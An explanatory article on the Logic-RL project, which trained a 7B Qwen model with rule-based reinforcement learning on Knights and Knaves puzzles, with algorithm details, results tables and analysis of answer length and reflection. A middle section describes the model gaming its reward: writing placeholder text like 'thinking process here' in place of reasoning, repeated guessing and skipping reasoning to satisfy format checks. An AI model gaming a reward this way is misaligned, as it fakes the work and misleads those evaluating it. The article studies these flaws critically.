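# Logic-RL: training a 7B language model to reason on Knights and Knaves puzzles

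## What Logic-RL is and how it followed DeepSeek-R1

Logic-RL is a research paper and open-source project from February 2025. A team led by Tian Xie, then an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, trained a small language model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles. The model had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). A short program marked its answers, and nobody wrote out solutions for it to copy. The team wanted to know whether this was enough to produce the long, self-checking style of reasoning that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported a month earlier in R1, a model almost a hundred times the size. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that it was. More surprisingly, they also reported that training on the puzzles improved the model's results on problems from two American school mathematics competitions, the AIME and the AMC.

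### Reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next.

Reinforcement learning uses that variation. The model attempts a question several times, each attempt gets a score, and the training software changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less. This repeats with new questions for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A person or another model has to produce those examples first, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions and a way to score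 the attempts.

For chatbots, the scorer is often a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A rule-based reward replaces it with a fixed program, which might compare the model's final number with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests. Such a program doesn't grade the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right number through nonsense scores as well as a careful one. But it is more reliable. DeepSeek's researchers avoided neural scorers for R1's reasoning training because they had seen models raise their scores in ways the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Fixed programs have loopholes too, and Logic-RL ran into some early on.

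The training software also needs to know what counts as a good score. DeepSeek used an algorithm named GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If the model makes $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

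Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

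The parameters then move so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term is the KL penalty, which has weight $\beta$ and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. PPO, the older standard algorithm, uses an additional network to evaluate attempts, typically one as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't use that network, so it needs fewer computing resources.

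### What DeepSeek reported and what it released

In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described two models. DeepSeek built the first, R1-Zero, from its own base model, V3-Base. A base model has only been trained to predict text, whereas an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek used no SFT and applied GRPO with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The prompt asked for reasoning first and an answer second. The researchers deliberately left out advice on how to reason so that they could watch what developed without it.

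R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began rechecking earlier steps and trying other approaches. The paper presents one such passage as an "aha moment", a description that later researchers disputed. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

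R1, the second model, was DeepSeek's attempt to fix this, and its recipe has four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand long, readable worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. A fresh round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning examples. For these, DeepSeek sampled many answers from the stage-two model and kept only the correct ones.
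4. A second round of reinforcement learning, which also covered helpfulness and harmlessness.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, about level with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time.

R1-Zero's training was on a scale far beyond the reach of most academic groups. It ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, according to the version of the paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. That makes roughly 5.3 million attempts, each of which could run to tens of thousands of tokens.

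It was unclear whether a similar method would work on a small model, and DeepSeek's own evidence was discouraging. Its researchers applied R1-Zero's method to a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and reached 47.0% on AIME. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on R1's answers, a technique called distillation, it reached 72.6%. They concluded that distillation from a large model works better for small models. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that early trials on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and that the answers became repetitive as they got longer. But it also reports that reinforcement learning brought Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruct version. Size alone therefore did not determine whether the method worked, and the choice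 of starting model seems to have mattered a good deal.

DeepSeek published the weights (trained parameters) of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models, so anyone could download and run them, but it did not publish the training code or data. Hugging Face announced a project to rebuild the missing parts in *Open-R1*, which points out that outsiders could not know which training settings worked best or how these should change with the size and family of the model. The data statement in the later *Nature* version of the R1 paper links to samples of the training data and prompts, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) noted that the paper did not include the training data itself.

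### The replications of early 2025

Researchers began filling the gap within days. By May 2025 there were enough attempts for a survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, which divides them into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Four of the reinforcement learning projects give a fair idea of the field Logic-RL entered.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, kept training cheap by using arithmetic games such as countdown, where the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target. SimpleRL, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used mathematics problems. Volcengine's *动手复现 DeepSeek-R1-Zero 顿悟时刻*, a Chinese developers' guide to reproducing R1-Zero, describes SimpleRL as the R1-Zero method applied to 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. DeepScaleR came from a group at Berkeley, and Open-Reasoner-Zero from the Chinese company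 StepFun and Tsinghua University.

| Project | Date (2025) | Starting model | Training task | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | 24 January | Qwen2.5-3B base | Countdown and multiplication | Self-checking and search appear for under $30 of computing; a 0.5B model fails to learn them |
| SimpleRL | Late January | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 MATH problems | AIME 2024 accuracy doubles to 33.3% |
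| DeepScaleR | February | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | About 40,000 mathematics problems | 43.1% on AIME 2024, above OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March (paper) | Qwen2.5 base models, up to 32B | Mathematics and other reasoning problems | Beats DeepSeek's own 32B reinforcement learning run in a tenth of the steps |

DeepScaleR started from a model already trained on R1's answers, so its result shows how far more training can extend such reasoning, not whether the reasoning can arise from scratch. Every starting model in the table, like Logic-RL's, belongs to the Qwen family or descends from it. If Qwen models respond unusually well to this kind of training, all five projects would overstate how well it works on other models.

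### Puzzles with one provable answer

Xie and colleagues acknowledge on the project page that Logic-RL drew heavily on TinyZero. They chose different training material from most of the field. They objected to common mathematics datasets because the problems vary in difficulty in uncontrolled ways, which makes it hard to tell what kind of problem a model has got better at. They wanted questions that a program could generate in any quantity, at a chosen level of difficulty, and mark with certainty.

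Logic-RL used Knights and Knaves, a type of puzzle that the logician Raymond Smullyan made popular in the 1970s. Each inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Each makes a statement, and the solver must work out who is which. The puzzles came from a dataset that Chulin Xie (not the Xie of Logic-RL), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). They had built it to test whether language models reason or rely on memorized answers. Their fine-tuned models became nearly perfect on the puzzles they had trained on but did worse on slightly altered versions, although fine-tuning also made them better at new puzzles.

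The example in the Logic-RL paper has two inhabitants:

- Zoey: "Oliver is not a knight."
- Oliver: "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

An "if and only if" statement is true when its two halves are both true or both false. With two people there are four possible assignments of knight and knave. An assignment is valid only if every knight's statement is true and every knave's statement is false.

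| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | Impossible: both knights have lied |
| Knight | Knave | True | True (both halves are false) | Impossible: Oliver, a knave, has told the truth |
| Knave | Knight | False | True (both halves are true) | Consistent |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | Impossible: Zoey, a knave, has told the truth |

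Only the third row is consistent, so Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A shorter argument gives the same answer. If Oliver is a knight, his statement and its first half are both true, so Zoey must be a knave. If he is a knave, his statement and its first half are both false, so the second half must be true, which again makes Zoey a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Oliver is a knight.

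A puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of people, from 2 to 8, and the number of logical operators combined in their statements, from 1 to 4. The operators are "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "if and only if". Each extra person doubles the number of possible assignments, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight, so a blind guess is right a quarter of the time on the smallest puzzles and less than half a percent of the time on the largest. Xie and colleagues trained on puzzles with 3 to 7 people and kept the 8-person ones as an out-of-distribution test, which uses puzzles unlike the training data.

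Each puzzle is generated to have exactly one correct solution, so marking is never ambiguous. Countdown puzzles are just as easy to generate and mark, but several different sums may reach the target. Xie and colleagues also describe the puzzles as new to the model. That is fair for the individual puzzles, which a program assembled from templates, but less likely to be true of the genre, which has been in print for decades and is common on the web.

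DeepSeek had trained R1 on logic problems as well as mathematics and code. The later version of its paper lists 15,000 logic problems among the training questions, some of them synthetic deduction puzzles. Logic-RL in effect used this small part of R1's training on its own.

### The authors and the two releases

The paper has ten authors. Five, including Xie and the corresponding author Chong Luo, give Microsoft Research Asia as their affiliation. Three belong to Ubiquant, a Chinese quantitative investment firm, and two list themselves as independent. According to a footnote, Xie and another author, Yuqian Hong, did the work as interns at Microsoft.

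The project first appeared as code. The software index Ecosyste.ms, in *Logic-RL* (2025), dates its GitHub repository to 2 February 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out. On the repository's front page, Xie, Ren and colleagues (2025) announced that they had "successfully reproduced DeepSeek R1 Zero" with 2,000 puzzles and 400 training steps. The page names only four authors and includes a suggested citation dated 3 February.

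The scores at that point were modest for such an announcement. Training had raised the model's accuracy on 5-person puzzles from 0.11 to 0.34, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.32) and o1 (0.38), but it still failed about two puzzles out of three.

The paper followed on 20 February. Its model trained on just under 5,000 puzzles for 3,600 steps and reached an accuracy of 0.92 on 5-person puzzles. Compared with the earlier release, the training had nine times as many steps and slightly more than twice as many puzzles. The team had also changed the algorithm. The instructions in the February repository launch a GRPO script on four graphics processors, whereas the model in the paper learned with a modified version of REINFORCE++. Because all three things changed, the two scores cannot show how much each change contributed.

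## The training recipe and the ways the model gamed its reward

The model received the same short system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's question) with every puzzle. Like R1-Zero's prompt, it instructed the model to reason between "think" tags and then answer between "answer" tags. The answer had to state whether each person was a knight or a knave, in the form "(1) Zoey is a knight". Xie and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that the model's output starts inside the reasoning section. They found this made the format much easier for a base model to follow.

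### What each kind of answer earned

A program scored each output in two parts. The format reward was +1 for the correct format and −1 for a wrong one. The answer reward was +2 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a readable but wrong one, and −2 if the program found no answer or could not read it. The program checked the answer only if the format was correct, so an output with the wrong format also received the −2.

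| Output | Format reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right layout, correct solution | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Right layout, wrong solution | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Right layout, unreadable solution | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong layout | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Logic-RL's scoring program gave no partial credit. An answer that got six of seven people right earned the same −0.5 as one that got nobody right. The published descriptions make this a little unclear. Xie and colleagues' formula assigns −1.5 to an answer that "partially mismatches" the solution. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which reused the puzzles and the reward, describes −2 as the score for a completely incorrect answer.

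Suppose the model ignores the logic and guesses, but keeps to the layout. On a 3-person puzzle it is right one time in eight, so its average score is

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3 + \tfrac{7}{8}\times(-0.5) \approx -0.06$$

A random guess in the correct format is right one time in 128 on a 7-person puzzle and earns an average reward of −0.47. A malformed output scores −3, so a model that struggles with the layout can gain 2.5 points or more per puzzle by learning the format, before it has learned any logic.

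The training software subtracts a baseline from the scores, so only the differences between them matter, not their signs. Adding 3 to every total would turn them into 6, 2.5, 2 and 0 and leave the training unchanged. A wrong answer can therefore have a positive advantage. If three of four attempts at a puzzle are malformed and the fourth is well-formed but wrong, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single right answer gets among three wrong ones.

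In small replications, models learned to earn the format reward first. Volcengine's *R1-Zero(GRPO)的复现实验记录,踩坑问题(小模型)*, a developer's notes on repeating R1-Zero with small models, reports that the base model first optimized for the format reward instead of thinking, and its answers got shorter. The LessWrong post *In open RLVR improvement depends on the instrument* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) reports that format improved much more than accuracy when each was the only reward. The post then combines the two, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. Logic-RL also gives the answer more weight, with 4 points between the best and worst answer rewards and 2 between the two format rewards.

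### The seven behaviors

Xie and colleagues developed their final reward rules by reading the model's outputs and closing loopholes as they found them. Under the early rules, they consistently saw seven forms of what they call reward hacking. They don't say which rule stopped which behavior, but the rules they mention are fairly easy to match to the behaviors they list.

| What the model did | Rule that answers it | Exploit or format failure? |
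|---|---|---|
| Skipped the reasoning and answered directly | The think tags must appear | Mild exploit |
| Put its reasoning inside the answer tags | The program must be able to extract the conclusion | Mostly a format failure |
| Guessed repeatedly without reasoning | Each tag must appear exactly once | Exploit, if the program accepts any of the guesses |
| Added irrelevant nonsense to the answer | The conclusion must be readable | Unclear |
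| Gave the correct answer in a form the program could not read | The program must be able to extract the conclusion | Format failure |
| Went back to reasoning after giving an answer | The tags must come in the right order, once each | Format failure |
| Repeated the question, or wrote "thinking process here" | The reasoning must be genuine | Exploit |

The clearest exploit is writing "thinking process here" instead of actual reasoning. The system prompt's template contains the words "reasoning process here", so the model is more or less copying it, and a program that checks only for tags gives this full marks for format. Repeated guessing could earn even more reward if the program accepted any matching answer among several, because four different guesses at a 3-person puzzle would succeed half the time. Skipping the reasoning is milder, since it defeats the purpose of the training but doesn't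 earn extra points by itself.

When the program can't read a correct answer, the model gets −1 instead of +3, so this is not an exploit. Going back to think after a hasty answer is arguably sensible, and causes trouble only because the program expects a single answer at the end. Sometimes the checker is at fault. The developer in the Volcengine notes found that an instruct model missed its reward because it kept adding a line break that the format check did not allow for. The developer changed the pattern to expect a line break, but the new pattern did not suit the base model, which did not tend to add one.

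### Was the final reward "nearly unhackable"?

This account comes from Xie and colleagues. They don't report how often each behavior occurred under the early rules, or how often similar behavior persisted under the final ones, so readers can't check it. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, complains more generally that hand-picked examples often hide the weaknesses of this kind of training.

The weak point is the rule that the reasoning must be genuine. Xie and colleagues describe no test for this, and matching tags cannot test it. Their released program counts the tags and compares their positions but does not examine the text between them. A similar check in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, has the same limit. In the documentation on Mintlify, a sample output with only "Reasoning here." between its think tags gets the full score. Logic-RL's trained model also switched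 to Chinese in the middle of its English reasoning, and no rule penalized this.

The answer reward discourages empty reasoning, but how strongly depends on the puzzle. Before training, the model solved 40% of 3-person puzzles. At that rate, with the right layout, it would average +0.9 points, compared with −0.06 for guessing. It solved only 2% of 7-person puzzles, which would average −0.43, compared with −0.47 for guessing. So at the start the model had almost nothing to gain from reasoning about the largest puzzles, and the incentive had to come from the smaller puzzles in the mix.

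This makes filler a losing strategy on most puzzles once the model can reason better than chance. But a faulty argument that ends in the right answer still earns +3, so the reward doesn't ensure that the written reasoning is sound. It would be fairer to describe the reward as hard to exploit by guessing than as "nearly unhackable".

### The starting model

The strict format also affected the choice of model. Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the math model SimpleRL had used, but it often answered with blocks of Python code, which broke the format rules. Removing the system prompt and penalizing certain kinds of markup did not fully fix the problem.

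The researchers then compared the base and instruct versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The curves for accuracy, reward and answer length were nearly the same, though the base model's answers grew faster. The instruct model scored slightly higher on the test puzzles, so they chose an instruct model for the main run. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a variant built for very long inputs, but don't explain why they preferred it to the ordinary version.

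R1-Zero started from a base model, so Logic-RL reproduces it less closely than the repository's announcement suggests. The similar curves make this less worrying, at least for performance on the puzzles.

### REINFORCE++ with two changes

Like GRPO, REINFORCE++ does without PPO's additional network, but it uses a different baseline. In *REINFORCE++* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues, who developed the algorithm, compare each attempt with everything in the current batch, not only with attempts at the same question:

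$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\text{batch})}{\mathrm{std}(\text{batch})}$$

Suppose a batch contains four attempts at an easy puzzle, all correct (+3), and four at a hard one, all wrong (−0.5). Under GRPO, every advantage would be zero. REINFORCE++ uses the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, 1.25 and 1.75, so each attempt at the easy puzzle gets an advantage of +1 and each attempt at the hard one gets −1. Training then makes all four attempts at the hard puzzle less likely, even though they received the same reward.

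GRPO has the opposite problem. If three attempts are wrong (−0.5) and one is unreadable (−1), dividing by the group's small standard deviation turns the half-point gap into an advantage of −1.73 for the unreadable one. GRPO gives that gap the same weight as the 3.5 points between a wrong answer and a right one, whereas REINFORCE++ would keep the gap small in a mixed batch. Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's estimate is biased for any finite group, because each score affects the standard deviation that divides it. The bias shrinks as the number of attempts grows, and they are considering batches of 1,024 or more. Their argument is weaker for Logic-RL, whose batches had 64.

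Logic-RL followed GRPO in changing how REINFORCE++ handles the KL penalty. Standard REINFORCE++ subtracts the penalty from the reward before computing the advantage. Logic-RL instead adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Because the reward no longer includes the penalty and later rewards aren't discounted, every token in an answer gets credit for the answer's whole score.

The second change concerns how to estimate the drift from the reference model. A simple estimate for one token is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its probability under the reference copy. This is negative whenever the token has become less likely, although the true average drift never is. GRPO's version is

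$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, the simple estimate gives −0.69 and GRPO's gives +0.31. If it has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, they give +0.69 and +0.19. Xie and colleagues considered GRPO's estimate more stable because it is never negative.

Hu and colleagues disagree, at least when this estimate serves as a separate loss. They object to the strength of its pull back toward the reference model, which is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$, or 99 for a token that has become 100 times rarer. They recommend half the squared logarithm of the ratio instead, which gives a pull of only 4.6 for the same token, so rare tokens can't dominate in the same way. The flaw probably made little difference in Logic-RL, where the penalty's weight of 0.001 reduces 99 to about 0.1, compared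 with advantages of around 1. Xie and colleagues also found that dropping the KL penalty sometimes helped, especially with a strong starting model.

### Training settings and the order of the puzzles

Training ran for 3,600 steps, each with 8 attempts at each of 8 puzzles. That comes to about 230,000 attempts, a twenty-third of R1-Zero's total, and each puzzle came up about six times. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, stayed at $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was 0.7. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and one that reached the limit while still reasoning scored −3 because it had no answer tags.

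Xie and colleagues trained the model on puzzles of different sizes mixed together from the start, rather than using curriculum learning, which begins with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. To compare the two approaches, they trained one model on 3-person puzzles, then 4-person puzzles and so on up to 7, with one pass through each set, and another on all the sizes at once. The curriculum led slightly in the middle of training and made a negligible difference early on. They conclude that the evidence does not establish a practical need for a curriculum, given the extra work of training in stages. Their choice of mixed puzzles for the main run fits this conclusion better than it fits their introduction, which says that a well-designed curriculum "always outperforms" random order.

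### Which algorithm worked best

Xie and colleagues also ran PPO and GRPO on the puzzles. PPO reached the highest accuracy and reward but was 138% slower than REINFORCE++. GRPO was the weakest of the three, trailing REINFORCE++ on nearly every measure. They chose REINFORCE++ as a compromise between accuracy and speed. They compared the algorithms using smoothed training curves and reported no repeated runs, so some of the gap between REINFORCE++ and GRPO could be due to chance.

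Later papers disagree about whether REINFORCE++ or GRPO does better on this kind of puzzle. Hu and colleagues report an average score of 62.1 for REINFORCE++ and 55.7 for GRPO. GRPO did about as well on puzzles with two or three people, but worse from four people on, and especially badly with eight. This agrees with Logic-RL, although Hu and colleagues were testing their own algorithm, REINFORCE++. Yang and colleagues, who were trying to improve both algorithms, found plain REINFORCE++ slightly worse than GRPO. They suspect this is because REINFORCE++ lowers the probability of every attempt at a puzzle that the model can't yet solve, as in the easy-and-hard example above.

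The two teams tested slightly different versions of the algorithms. Yang and colleagues used GRPO without its original length normalization, which biases training according to answer length. The GRPO formula in the Logic-RL paper includes that normalization. They also kept the KL penalty in REINFORCE++'s reward, whereas Logic-RL moved it to the loss. Their learning rate was two and a half times Logic-RL's, and they used 64 puzzles per batch instead of 8. The ranking of the two algorithms seems to depend on such details, so Logic-RL's result is weak evidence that REINFORCE++ is better in general.

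The absolute scores differ even more. With REINFORCE++ and the same starting model, Yang and colleagues reached 0.54 on 5-person puzzles, compared with 0.92 in Logic-RL. Differences in testing may explain part of this gap, since Yang and colleagues measured the untrained model at 0.22 on 3-person puzzles, while Xie and colleagues measured it at 0.40.

Yang and colleagues' paper also shows how Logic-RL's setup became a test bed for new training methods. The setup suits this purpose because accuracy on the puzzles improved gradually over five passes through the data, whereas in their mathematics experiments it leveled off within 100 steps. They studied the effect of improbable tokens, which produce disproportionately large changes to the parameters and can outweigh the effect of the others. Giving improbable tokens slightly less weight raised REINFORCE++'s average on puzzles with 3 to 7 people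 from 0.56 to 0.67. Updating them before the other tokens raised it to 0.72, and combining the two methods raised it to 0.79.

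## What changed during training: accuracy, answer length and reflection

Over the 3,600 steps of the main run, the model's average accuracy on Knights and Knaves puzzles rose from 0.19 to 0.89. The table gives the scores Xie and colleagues report for each number of people in a puzzle, along with those of the first release, which was trained for only 400 steps.

| People | Before training | Logic-RL, first release | Logic-RL, paper | o3-mini-high | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | GPT-4o |
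|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
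| Average | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On 8-person puzzles, which the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.67. (The paper's table misprints this gain of 0.66 as 0.48.) The trained model's accuracy fell by 0.11 from 6 to 7 people, both sizes in the training set, and by 0.13 from 7 to 8, so there is little sign that the unfamiliar size itself lowered accuracy further. However, the 8-person puzzles come from the same generator as the training puzzles and differ from them only in size.

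Only o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting, averaged higher than Logic-RL's model. But Logic-RL's model had made about 230,000 attempts at this one type of puzzle during training. Two other 7B models, specialized in mathematics, averaged 0.08 and 0.10.

The score for o1 is hard to believe. It is less than half of o3-mini-high's, and on 3- and 4-person puzzles o1 did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. Xie and colleagues don't explain this. A 3-person puzzle has only eight possible answers, so a problem with the test seems likelier than a failure of logic. For example, a length limit may have cut o1 off, or the scoring program may have failed to read its answers. R1's scores look odd too, since it did better with 7 people than with 3. I wouldn't put much weight on the ranking of the outside models, but the comparison before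 and after training doesn't depend on it.

These models all date from early 2025 or before, and their makers have since replaced them. A later project, *Enigmata*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated puzzles and also reports that it beat o1 and o3-mini-high, though on different puzzle tests.

### What the longer answers contained

The average answer grew almost linearly from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during the first 1,000 training steps. Xie and colleagues report that in these longer answers, the model expressed doubt and rechecked steps. It also tried a person as a knight and then as a knave, and backtracked when one case failed. Before giving its final answer, it often summarized its conclusions and checked every statement against them.

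One of their examples has five people:

- William: he and Chloe are both knights.
- Chloe: Lily is a knight.
- Lily: William is a knave and Jack is a knight.
- Jack: William is a knave.
- Logan: Lily is a knave if and only if William is.

The model starts by assuming that William is a knight. Chloe would then have to be a knight too, but the model notes that it hasn't looked at Chloe's statement yet. It concludes that William can't be a knight "because it would lead to a contradiction". This is a mistake, because an unchecked statement isn't a contradiction. The conclusion is still correct, because if William were a knight, Chloe would be one too, which would make Lily a knight, and Lily's statement would then make William a knave. Xie and colleagues label the passage "Hesitate" and don't mention the error.

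The model then assumes that Chloe is a knight, works out the others from there, and checks the result against the statements. The check matters more than the reasoning before it, because each puzzle has exactly one solution, so an assignment that fits all the statements must be correct however the model arrived at it. Guessing and then checking properly can therefore solve these puzzles, and accuracy can rise a long way without the deductions becoming sound.

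In another example, the model handles "if P then Q" correctly. Samuel says that if Jack is a knight, then Lily is a knave. The model uses the rule that such a statement is false only when P is true and Q is false. Jack and Lily are both knights, so Samuel is lying. This surprised Xie and colleagues because nothing in the Logic-RL training data explained the rule. But introductory logic textbooks cover it, so it was very probably in the model's pretraining data.

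### Why length can grow without better reasoning

Answers plausibly grew longer because the extra reasoning helped solve the puzzles. On a 7-person puzzle, a 500-token answer leaves about 70 tokens per person, which isn't much for considering that person as both a knight and a knave and checking a statement. If longer attempts are right more often, training will favor them.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless warn against treating length as a measure of reasoning. They compare two runs with the same algorithm and starting model. In one, accuracy and reward improved while the answers got slightly shorter. In the other, the answers kept getting longer, but neither accuracy nor reward improved. Length and accuracy therefore don't always increase together, but we can't tell why from this comparison because the runs also differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty.

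The choice of training data can by itself greatly affect answer length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a Qwen vision-language model's answers became much shorter when it trained on one dataset, and grew longer when the researchers added a second dataset of mathematics problems.

The training algorithm can also favor length directly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced one such bias to GRPO, which divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. An answer with advantage $A_i$ and length $|o_i|$ therefore gives each of its tokens a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$:

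| Answer | Weight per token at 500 tokens | Weight per token at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, advantage −1 | −0.002 | −0.0005 |
| Right, advantage +1 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty that a token in the short one gets. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short right answers more than long ones. Over many steps, wrong answers tend to get longer.

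Liu and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with about the same accuracy. But length rose along with reward under both versions at first, so the bias accounts for only part of the growth.

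Their figures for R1-Zero also suggest that the bias was not the main cause of the longer answers, since it should have lengthened incorrect answers much more than correct ones. Both kinds were about eight times as long as the base model's (4,965 characters against 621 for correct answers, and 8,206 against 1,039 for incorrect ones). The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero also solved harder problems that the base model had failed.

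Logic-RL's main run used REINFORCE++, not GRPO, but the objective that Hu and colleagues write down for REINFORCE++ also divides by answer length. Whether the run had the length bias depends on the code in verl, the training library it used, and descriptions of that code differ. Liu and colleagues list verl's PPO code among those with a length bias, while Yang and colleagues describe verl as averaging over all the tokens in a batch. With that method, if a batch held one 500-token answer and one 2,000-token answer, both would be divided by 2,500. Every token with the same advantage would then carry the same weight, so a long wrong answer would not get a smaller penalty per token. The bias may therefore have contributed to Logic-RL's longer answers, but nobody has shown that it did. Rerunning the training with a fixed divisor would settle the question.

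*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a related effect for PPO. When a setting called $\lambda$ is below 1, PPO favors longer answers if the reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive. This derivation doesn't cover Logic-RL, even though its wrong answers score below zero, because REINFORCE++ assigns every token the whole score of its answer, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$.

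### Was there an "aha moment"?

DeepSeek's "aha moment" suggested that reflection might appear suddenly during training. Xie and colleagues looked for such a jump by counting words over the first 1,800 steps. "Check", "verify", "let's" and "yet" slowly became more common, but none of them jumped. They also found self-reflection, exploration and verification as early as step 10, when the model had made only 640 attempts. They conclude that there was probably no sudden aha moment.

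The word counts are weaker evidence than the observation at step 10. If they are counts per answer, they would quadruple when answers became four times as long, even if the model used the words at the same rate. A steady rise in the use of "verify" also doesn't rule out a sudden improvement in how well the model verifies.

The conclusion agrees with a pilot study from two weeks earlier. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 problems from the MATH dataset to base models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They collected 40,000 answers from each model at a range of temperatures and searched them for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Qwen2.5 models used such phrases the most, while Llama-3.1-8B used none. In their later paper, the researchers also found reflection in R1-Zero's base model, including an answer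 that contains the word "Aha!"

Much of this early reflection was useless. Most of the reflective phrases from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model appeared in wrong answers. Sometimes the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, or rechecked repeatedly without finishing. The pilot study calls this superficial self-reflection.

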